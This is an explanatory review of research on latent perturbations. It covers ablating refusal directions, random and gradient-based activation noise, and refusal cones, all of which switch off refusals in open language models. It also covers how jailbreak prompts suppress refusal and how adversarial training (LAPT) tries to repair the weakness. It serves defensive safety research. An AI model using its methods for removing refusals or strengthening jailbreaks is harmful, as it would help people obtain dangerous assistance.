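# Using latent-perturbation findings to make the safety alignment of language models more robust

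## What is a latent perturbation, and what does it show about safety training?

Safety alignment is the part of training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A model trained this way refuses nearly all such requests when users word them plainly. But researchers who run the model on their own computers can often switch off the refusals by changing the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the reply, while leaving the prompt and the model's trained parameters unchanged. Such a change is called a latent perturbation, "latent" because it alters internal quantities that users never see. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to fix this weakness by perturbing a model during training and teaching it to refuse anyway.

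### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It writes a reply by repeating that step. Inside the model, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small neural network processes each token separately. The model's weights are the parameters that determine these computations. They are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, and it varies with the prompt.

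*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later work on refusal has adopted. Each layer computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector, rather than replacing it. The paper calls the running total, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

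Because layers add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 12 remains available to every later layer. The additive structure also means that no single number in the vector has a privileged meaning, since rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. This is one reason researchers look for a direction that represents refusal rather than a single number.

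Models learn to refuse through fine-tuning, a further round of training after they have learned to predict text. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) name the two usual methods in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model harmful requests together with refusals and raises the probability of those refusals. Preference optimisation takes two replies to the same request and shifts probability towards the better one. Both methods score only the output text, so they don't constrain how the activations represent a refusal or whether that representation survives a disturbance. Gu and colleagues hypothesise that this lack of constraint causes the fragility.

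### Perturbing an activation

Write $h$ for the activation of a token at some layer. A latent perturbation replaces it with

$$h' = h + d$$

where $d$ is a vector that the experimenter chooses. The remaining layers then compute on $h'$ as if it were the model's own work. The experimenter also has to choose the layer or layers, the tokens, and the size of $d$. Size is the delicate one, since a large enough $d$ will wreck the output of any model, and a model that produces gibberish has not complied with anything. Gu and colleagues, whose activation probe searches for weak spots with vectors of this kind, rescale $d$ so that its mean and spread match those of $h$.

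The vector $d$ can be random noise, or the experimenter can compute it from the model. The best-known computed one is the refusal direction.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) built it from two small sets of prompts, a set $H$ of harmful instructions and a set $B$ of harmless ones. They ran the model on both, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

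$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Each combination of layer and token position near the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply, gives a candidate for $r$. The researcher tests the candidates and keeps the one that affects refusal most. The public implementation uses only 32 prompts of each kind.

Two interventions test whether $r$ really controls the behaviour. Addition puts the direction into the activations of a harmless prompt, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

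$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Directional ablation removes it from the activations of a harmful prompt. With $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$, the same direction scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The product $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. In two dimensions, if $h = (5, 0)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $\hat r \cdot h = 3$ and the ablated activation is $(3.2, -2.4)$. Both coordinates change, but the vector loses only its component along $\hat r$. Ablation is therefore a latent perturbation whose $d$ depends on the prompt. Researchers usually apply it at every layer and every token so that no later layer can add the direction back.

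Arditi and colleagues reported that, in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablating the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers still compute the direction in almost the same way on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does so for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, except that it sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them.

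The ablation formula sets the component along $\hat r$ to zero, but that component isn't necessarily zero for harmless prompts. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that zeroing the component clearly reduced performance, and they set it to its average on harmless prompts instead.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers usually measure such an intervention by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack produces a response judged harmful. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the ablation test on four models with 200 harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction raised the rate from between 1.0% and 2.5% to between 60.0% and 92.0%.

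The word "judged" carries some weight here. The judge is normally another language model, since nobody can read all the responses, and Coalson and Hong acknowledge that automated judges misclassify some outputs. Nor does a rate mean much without the name of the attack. Across the six kinds of jailbreak prompt that they tried on Llama2-7B, the rate ran from 1.1% to 58.0%. (A jailbreak prompt is an input that someone has written or optimised to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request.)

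A model can also achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. Studies therefore also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often using test prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Lowering one measure tends to raise the other, so evaluating any defence requires both. Llama2-7B complied with only 72% of such prompts before anyone tried to make it more robust, while the other four models in Coalson and Hong's study complied with 94% to 100%.

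### One direction or several

Later studies have revised the claim that a single direction governs refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones containing infinitely many directions, each able to control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal, and found the two at different tokens. On their account, a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

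In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities, and of questions too vague to answer. On the model Gemma-2-9B the directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). Yet adding any of them had about the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Removing a direction, called ablation, was more selective. Ablating the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

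So the model has more than one refusal direction, but the others add less robustness than one might expect because they do not act as backups. In Coalson and Hong's four models, any other refusal directions did not keep the models refusing once the main one was removed. The other directions matter more for repairing the model, since a repair that protects one direction may do nothing for the rest.

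### Why prompts are part of the problem

A prompt determines a model's activations, so a chat user can in principle push them in the same direction that an experimenter would, even though the user cannot directly subtract a vector from them.

Coalson and Hong measured the activation of the refusal direction for six kinds of jailbreak prompt. Some came from an optimiser with access to the model's internals, some from another language model that rewrote the request, and some from templates that people had shared online. Although the text of these attacks differs greatly, all six kinds lowered the activation in most cases, by up to 83% compared with the same harmful requests in plain wording.

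A drop in activation could be a side effect, so Yu and colleagues ran a causal test using four kinds of jailbreak prompt that had succeeded against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They first checked how each attack moved the activations and found that the average shift pointed against the refusal direction far more closely than chance would explain. When they reran the same prompts while holding the component along the refusal direction at its usual level for plainly worded harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

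The second step is a little less decisive than it looks, because adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. Pinning the component at a high level might therefore force a refusal however the jailbreak worked. Coalson and Hong report a useful control on a Gemma2-9B model with extra refusal training. One jailbreak succeeded on 82.0% of requests and suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction reduced the success rate to 0.0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have stopped the attack. It doesn't fully rule out forced refusals, but together with the measured suppression, it makes it quite plausible that the jailbreak works largely by suppressing refusal.

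Coalson and Hong ran ablation and jailbreak prompts on the same models and requests, so their results allow a rough estimate of how well ablation substitutes for jailbreak prompts.

| Model | No attack | Refusal direction ablated | Most successful of six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 82.0% |

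On Llama3-8B, ablating the refusal direction does far more damage than any of the prompts, which makes sense if an experimenter can set activations that those prompts do not reach. On Gemma2-9B, however, the best jailbreak beats ablation by 22 percentage points, so a prompt can do more damage than ablating this one direction. The refusal direction looks like a weak point that many attacks share, but it doesn't seem to fully explain how they work.

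### Who can reach what

How much a latent perturbation matters in practice depends on what an attacker can touch.

Most users can only send a model text and read its replies. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives as typical cases ChatGPT and Gemini, both commercial services whose companies keep the models' internals private.

Access to weights means having a copy of the model itself, as with the Llama and Gemma models that anyone can download. Someone with a copy can run it, read and edit every activation, change any parameter, and fine-tune it on new data.

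*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) classes access to activations without the weights as partial or "grey-box" access, in which someone sees a model's intermediate representations but lacks full knowledge of its parameters. Ordinary chat services do not offer this. In practice, most people who can perturb activations, including the developer's own staff, already have the weights.

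Resistance to latent perturbations would not by itself make an open model safe to release, because someone who has downloaded the model and wants it to stop refusing can fine-tune it instead of applying a perturbation at every token. The case for building this resistance therefore depends on whether it also helps the model resist jailbreak prompts, which threaten every deployment, or, to some degree, later changes to the weights.

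Attackers can also use an open model to prepare attacks on a closed one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that many attacks on closed systems begin this way, with the attacker using the open model to compute exactly which changes do the most harm. Full access can also help a developer defend its own model, because it can search for weaknesses directly, while an outsider has to guess through prompts.

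### Repairing what one has found

Suppose a developer finds the refusal direction in a model, trains the model to keep refusing with that direction ablated, and repeats the ablation test. The attack success rate falls from 90% to nearly zero. This could mean that refusal no longer depends on any single component, but it could equally mean that the model has learned to refuse using a different direction that is just as easy to remove and that the test doesn't ablate.

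Distinguishing these cases requires a held-out attack, which played no part in the training, or an adaptive attack, which someone has designed or optimised against the repaired model. Repeating the test that found the weakness is not enough. For a safety-trained model, the unfamiliar attack may be a new perturbation of the activations, a new kind of jailbreak prompt, or a later round of fine-tuning that alters the weights. A model that resists one of these may not resist another. The central question for this approach is whether repairing a known weakness also protects a model against undiscovered ones.

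## How are weak directions found, and how stable are the findings?

Computing a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts finds only what separates those two sets. A more open-ended test pushes an activation in an arbitrary direction and checks whether the model still refuses. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the layers of 12 open models in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, and found that random noise at a single layer often led a safety-trained model to comply. The effect looks real, but the most striking numbers depend heavily on how the study counts successes.

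### The activation probe

The probe starts with a vector $\delta$ of random numbers and rescales it to match the activation $h$ that it will disturb:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers within one vector. The probe adds $\delta'$ to $h$ at one layer and can repeat this before each new token, in which case the effect builds up. Success rates generally rose as replies grew from 20 to 100 tokens.

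With the rescaling, researchers don't have to choose a strength for each model, and on some models it also prevents gibberish. Gu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the perturbed replies had an average perplexity of about 700 with rescaling and more than 600,000 without it. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, rescaling made little difference. The Llama figures are odd because even the unperturbed replies averaged 886, which is very high for text the model wrote. A few extreme replies may dominate these averages.

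The formula makes the perturbations seem large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as minor. The squared length of a vector with $n$ entries is $n(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so a perturbation with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation is exactly as long as the activation. If the mean is close to zero, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the activation $h$, and adding it rotates $h$ by about 45 degrees. The probe therefore tests whether the model still refuses when the noise is as large as the activation itself.

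To see how far a perturbation has moved the model, the study tracks the negative log-likelihood of the reply $y$ that the model originally gave to the prompt $x$:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given what came before. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. Then $L$ is about 1.05. If a perturbation lowers each probability to 0.5, $L$ rises to 6.9. The attraction of this signal is that nobody has to write a harmful answer in advance, since the model's own refusal is the reference point. But $L$ also rises when the model rewords its refusal or starts to ramble, so it measures sensitivity rather than harm. To count actual failures the study uses a judge, the language model QwQ-32B, which labels each perturbed reply safe or unsafe. Irrelevant or nonsensical replies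 count as safe unless they could do harm.

### Three success rates

The test set was the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Perturbing one layer at a time across all 12 models produced 43,200 replies. Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if the reply to request $i$ is unsafe when the probe perturbs layer $l$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ requests, the success rate for one layer is

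$$R(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(l)}$$

The peak-layer rate is the highest of these, and the layer that produces it is the peak layer. The any-layer rate counts a request as a success if perturbing at least one layer worked:

$$R_{\text{peak}} = \max_l R(l), \qquad R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_l A_i^{(l)}$$

The table gives the results for eight of the models. The "Base" models have had no fine-tuning.

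| Model | Layers | Unperturbed | Peak layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 28 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 28 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
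| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

The other four were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, with any-layer rates between 0.93 and 1.00.

Gu and colleagues conclude that tests of ordinary behaviour overestimate how robust safety training is, because the gap between base and safety-trained models shrinks under perturbation. In the any-layer column, the gap almost disappears. For Llama-3.1-8B, it falls from 0.31 (0.49 against 0.18) without perturbation to 0.06 (0.98 against 0.92). In the peak-layer column, however, the gap for this model is still 0.24 (0.66 against 0.42).

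### Many tries per request

Each request has one chance to go wrong under the unperturbed rate and between 28 and 80 under the any-layer rate. If perturbing each of 32 layers succeeded on 10% of requests, independently of the others, the any-layer rate would be $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or 97%. The judge's mistakes also accumulate across layers. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, again independently, the any-layer rate would be 81% even for a model that never complied with any request.

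However, successes at different layers are correlated. Gu and colleagues plotted every request against every layer for four models and found that a request vulnerable at one layer tended to be vulnerable at most later ones. The table also suggests a correlation for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has a peak-layer rate of 0.23 and an any-layer rate of 0.52. If its layers were independent, the other 39 would average only about 1% each, which would make the peak layer a strange outlier. The any-layer rate also depends on more than the number of layers tried, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has the most layers and one of the lower rates.

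Gu and colleagues infer from the correlation that fragility belongs to particular prompts and follows them through the whole network. But the correlation could also arise because some requests drew an unsafe reply before any perturbation, and these probably stay unsafe at many layers. The any-layer rate includes these requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Base, only 51 requests got a safe reply without perturbation, so at least 47 of the 98 successes needed no perturbation.

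Gu and colleagues also ran the probe on harmful tasks for AI agents, Arabic safety prompts and a set of prompts about legality, using two safety-trained models. All six any-layer rates were between 97% and 100%, so this measure does little to distinguish between models or kinds of request. The peak-layer rates varied much more. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the agent tasks, the rate rose from 36% to 66%, but for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Arabic prompts it rose only from 31.5% to 36.2%, a difference that could easily be noise.

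### The choice of seed and the choice of judge

The peak-layer rate partly avoids the many-tries problem because each request gets only one try per layer. But the best layer is chosen after the results are known. With 100 requests, each layer's rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the highest of about thirty rates will usually be an overestimate.

It also depends on the random seed, the number that determines which noise the computer generates. Gu and colleagues repeated the test on two models with three seeds.

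| Peak-layer rate | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.54 ± 0.12 |

The safety-trained model looks much more robust than the base model with seed 42, but less robust with seed 48. The study uses seed 42 for its main results. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce the numbers, but it doesn't make them representative. Ranking models by their peak-layer rate would require many seeds per model, and three seeds on two models are too few even to estimate how much the results vary.

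In the 2025 version of the paper, Gu and colleagues described this variation as not substantial. In the conference version, they interpret the same figures better, calling the variation notable and treating it as evidence that some directions are much weaker than others.

The location of the peak also varies between analyses. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct before their own robustness training, Gu and colleagues put it at layer 19 in one analysis and layer 14 in another. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base, they give layers 25 and 23. They also note that many models have several peaks of similar height, so a little noise can change which one is highest.

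The judge is another source of error. The researchers labelled 100 replies from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by hand, and QwQ-32B agreed with them on 79%. The other two judges they tried did worse, with DeepSeek-V3 at 69% and GPT-4 at 62%. The researchers don't report whether QwQ-32B's mistakes were mostly false alarms or mostly missed harm, so readers can't correct the success rates for them. One reason to suspect false alarms is that the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without perturbation, 18%, is high for plainly worded requests. Coalson and Hong measured 2.5% on the closely related Llama3-8B, though with different requests and a different judge.

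A cautious estimate is the peak-layer rate minus the unperturbed rate. By this estimate, random noise at that layer raises the rate by 17 to 35 percentage points for the five safety-trained models in the first table. This is a serious weakness, though smaller than the any-layer rates suggest, and even this estimate depends on a single seed and an unreliable judge.

### Random and gradient-based directions

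If some directions are weaker than others, a search should work better than random draws. Gu and colleagues also computed a perturbation from a gradient, which measures how the model's loss on a chosen piece of text responds to a small change in each number of the activation. They kept only the sign of each gradient entry and then applied the same rescaling.

On the two safety-trained models in this comparison, the gradient found more harmful directions than chance did, raising the peak-layer rate from 0.45 to 0.74 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.41 to 0.82 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the rate fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.64. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is smaller when measured against the seed test, where the highest of three random draws reached 0.65, but 0.82 is still clearly higher.

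It is less clear why it does so. Gu and colleagues propose that safety training leaves the model especially sensitive in directions connected with harmful answers. They support this with the finding that gradients computed from a harmful answer worked much better than gradients computed from a refusal, with peak-layer rates of 0.74 and 0.28 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The refusal gradients did worse than random noise on three of the four models. These results are puzzling because the published formula moves the activation in the direction that increases the loss. A small step in that direction should make the reference text less likely, whether that text is a refusal or a harmful answer. The step is not small, however, so the gradient may be a poor predictor of where the model ends up, and the proposed explanation needs a more direct test.

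The other evidence is a plot of how the negative log-likelihood changes along the two kinds of direction. Gu and colleagues say it rises about three times as steeply along the gradient, but the slopes they report (0.0033 and 0.0014) give a ratio of 2.4. According to the 2025 version, the plot comes from 20 samples on Llama-3.2-3B-Base. Because this is a base model, the plot can't show much about what safety training does to a model.

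The study also combined the random probe with GCG, an optimiser that searches for text to append to a harmful prompt. The probe seems to account for nearly all of the combined attack's success, although Gu and colleagues take the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a sign that the two attacks strengthen each other. On that model, GCG alone reached 0.14 and the combination reached 0.93, but the probe alone reached 0.92 in the main experiment. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the probe alone reached 0.94 in the main experiment and the combination reached 0.86. These comparisons between experiments are rough because the replies may have differed in length.

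### From one refusal direction to a cone

Gradients can also produce a direction that works across many prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it would cause refusal, and ablating it would prevent refusal without changing the answers to harmless requests. The usual method, which subtracts average activations, does not optimise for keeping those answers unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 with the usual direction ablated and 56.7 with the learned one ablated. Across seven models, using the learned direction reduced the drop in score by 40% on average.

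The procedure is not specific to refusal, so a researcher could search for other behaviours by changing the targets. Joad and colleagues cite Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who found directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction).

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They trained a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ so that every combination with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

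$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \text{ excluding zero}$$

This region is a cone. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Performance declined more slowly in larger Qwen models, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

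Perpendicular directions might still be different handles on one mechanism. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

But later layers compute on the altered activation, so they can indirectly change the component along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the usual refusal direction changed how the model's activations expressed a perpendicular refusal direction in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

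Several directions came close to full independence while still controlling refusal. Each new one tended to be less effective than the last, which could mean that the model has few independent mechanisms or that the search gets harder as constraints accumulate. The study's best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the independent directions together worked better with each one added, and with four or more it beat ablating the usual direction. Prompts can also affect these directions. Text that an optimiser had appended to harmful prompts suppressed one of them, and the attack succeeded 36% of the time. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that all their directions were trained on the same target replies, and that other regions controlling refusal may remain undiscovered.

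The cone doesn't explain why random noise breaks refusal. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random vector has on average a tenth of 1% of its squared length inside any given five-dimensional subspace, so the noise will almost never move the activation far along the cone. Dilution is a likelier explanation. Models rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so adding perpendicular noise of the same length as the activation shrinks every existing component by about 30%, including the refusal component. Neither study tests this explanation, and it may be incomplete, given that jailbreak prompts can suppress the refusal direction by far more than 30%.

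### The prompts behind a direction

The prompts used to compute a refusal direction can greatly affect how many refusals are stopped by ablating it. Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions, one per category, and ablated each on a common pool of requests that the model had refused. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating any single-category direction stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals, while ablating a direction computed from prompts in all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. On Llama-3-8B, the best single-category direction reached 39.1% and the mixed direction 69.5%. Ablating the safety direction on Gemma stopped only 1.8% of refusals in the common pool, which is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals.

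To see what the categories share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express an activation as a combination of a few learned features. They found a core of features common to all the categories and a larger set specific to particular topics or styles of refusal. Each category's direction is therefore a different mixture of largely the same features, which is consistent with the success of the mixed sample. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

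Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones, so a search on an intact model could miss them.

### Where the weights for refusal are

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal in the weights instead of the activations. They copied selected weights from each of two safety-trained models into an unaligned model of the same architecture. If the hybrid refused requests that the unaligned model had answered, the copied weights carried some of the refusal behaviour.

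The refusal behavior transferred mostly through the small neural networks that process each token separately, rather than through attention. In the larger of the two experiments, on one model pair and 100 harmful requests, copying all of those networks produced 61 refusals, while copying all of the attention weights produced 8. Over-refusal also transferred, with 33 of 100 harmless requests refused. Refusals of harmful requests peaked at 64 when the networks in six of the seven blocks of layers had been copied, then fell to 61 when the last block was added.

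Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, because their search picked that block first in all six combinations of model and test set. But in four of the six, the block led by only one request out of 30, and in the other two it tied with other blocks on refusals. On the 100-request set it produced 13 refusals, against 11 for the runner-up. The two models in each pair had disagreed on every request used, so the counts don't reflect ordinary use. The evidence for a difference between attention and the per-token networks is convincing for these models, but the evidence that refusal is concentrated in one block is weak.

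Gu and colleagues found peaks at later layers, such as layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These peaks would not conflict with the result about layers 8 to 11, even if that result were firmer. Later layers still use the output of early layers, so noise can disrupt refusal well after the layers where the model computes it.

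## What happens when a model is trained on the perturbations a probe has found?

Each time random noise at some layer breaks a refusal, the probe records the request, the layer and the safe reply the model would otherwise have given. Gu and colleagues used these records as training data. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), perturbs the model at the recorded layer and trains it to give its original safe reply anyway. The peak-layer success rate fell in all six models they trained, and by more than half in two of them. They published no safety results for models trained on the same replies without noise, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed.

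### The recorded failures

Gu and colleagues built the dataset, ASABench, by running the probe at every layer of eight models on the same 100 AdvBench requests as in the main experiment, with replies of 50 tokens. They kept a case only if the judge rated the original reply safe and the perturbed reply unsafe. The eight models have 296 layers in total, which gives 29,600 attempts, and 4,862 of these (about 16%) met the criterion. They used 60% of the resulting cases for training and 40% for testing.

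The filter usefully leaves out requests that a model would have answered without any noise. The split is more of a problem. Eight models and 100 requests make 800 combinations, with about six records for each on average. Neither version of the paper mentions a split by request, and if the researchers split the records at random, most of the vulnerable requests ended up in both halves. A model could then do well on the test partly because it had been trained to refuse the same requests.

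### Training with noise in place

For each training record, LAPT runs the model on the request $x$, adds noise $\delta'$ to the activation $h^{(l)}$ at the recorded layer $l$, and lets the later layers continue from there. The noise is random, with the same rescaling as in the probe. The loss is the cross-entropy on the original safe reply $y$:

$$L_{\text{LAPT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h^{(l)} + \delta'\big)$$

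The training loss is the negative log-likelihood that the probe tracked, computed with the noise in place. Noise that breaks a refusal raises this loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it again. The records don't include the noise vectors, so LAPT draws new noise of the same kind. It doesn't search for the most damaging noise.

Training lasts only 20 steps on four GPUs, which comes to 160 examples if the stated batch size of one applies to each GPU. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 57 seconds.

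Gu and colleagues then averaged the trained weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the final model keeps 10% of the change that training made to each weight. For each model, $\lambda$ was set to the largest value, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) within 0.05 of the original. This choice ensures that losses on CommonsenseQA are small, so they are weak evidence of how much the method harms the model's abilities. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a fairer test because it was not used to choose $\lambda$.

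### Results on the six models

| Model | Change kept | Peak layer | Peak-layer rate | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 20% | 17 → 16 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 9 → 7 | 0.60 → 0.28 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 30% | 27 → 14 | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 14 → 19 | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
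| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 20% | 23 → 15 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 17 → 14 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.78 |

Gu and colleagues also report the highest rates among the layers just before and just after each peak, and these fell too. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by one to five percentage points in five models but rose by nine points in Llama-3.1-8B-Base. They don't explain the increase.

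Models that kept more of the weight change after averaging generally improved more. The two that kept half of it improved most, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept a tenth, improved least. Keeping a somewhat larger share must have lowered this model's CommonsenseQA score by more than 0.05, or the selection rule would have picked that share. So the improvement may be small because LAPT quickly damages this model's abilities, rather than because it fails to make the model resist noise. Success rates from before the averaging would help settle this, but Gu and colleagues don't give them.

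The improvement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could also be noise. LAPT lowered this model's peak-layer rate by 0.05, but before training the rate varied by 0.23 across random seeds. All six rates reported for the model, three before training and three after, are multiples of 0.05, as they would be in a test on 20 requests. Neither version gives the sample size, but if it was 20, the drop in the peak-layer rate amounts to one request.

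The other five improvements range from 0.13 to 0.32. Some of these are also no larger than the seed variation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it is unlikely that all six models would improve if LAPT did nothing. So the training procedure as a whole probably makes models more resistant to this kind of noise, though the individual figures are rough.

### Requests outside the dataset

The 2025 version includes a test that avoids the overlap between requests. It uses HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, and the 420 AdvBench requests that Gu and colleagues had not used for ASABench. The table gives the percentage of requests that received an unsafe reply.

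| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 42.9 → 42.1 | 20.2 → 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.4 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 24.5 → 16.9 | 43.7 → 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.4 → 1.9 | 62.8 → 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 38.8 → 33.3 | 62.0 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5 → 44.5 | 37.1 → 33.4 |

Three models improved by 35 to 47 percentage points on HEx-PHI, far more than chance would explain. The other three barely changed or improved slightly. On AdvBench, the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed by four requests out of 420.

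Gu and colleagues don't say whether they perturbed the models during this test, so it is hard to tell what it measured. Before training, the AdvBench figure for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.4%, which is close to its unperturbed rate of 11% in the main experiment and far below its peak-layer rate of 43%. But the figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 45.5%, which is close to its peak-layer rate of 42% and far above its unperturbed rate of 18%. The figures for the other four models fit better with an unperturbed test. If the models were unperturbed, the test shows that LAPT models refuse plainly worded requests more often, which is useful but is also what ordinary refusal training is for.

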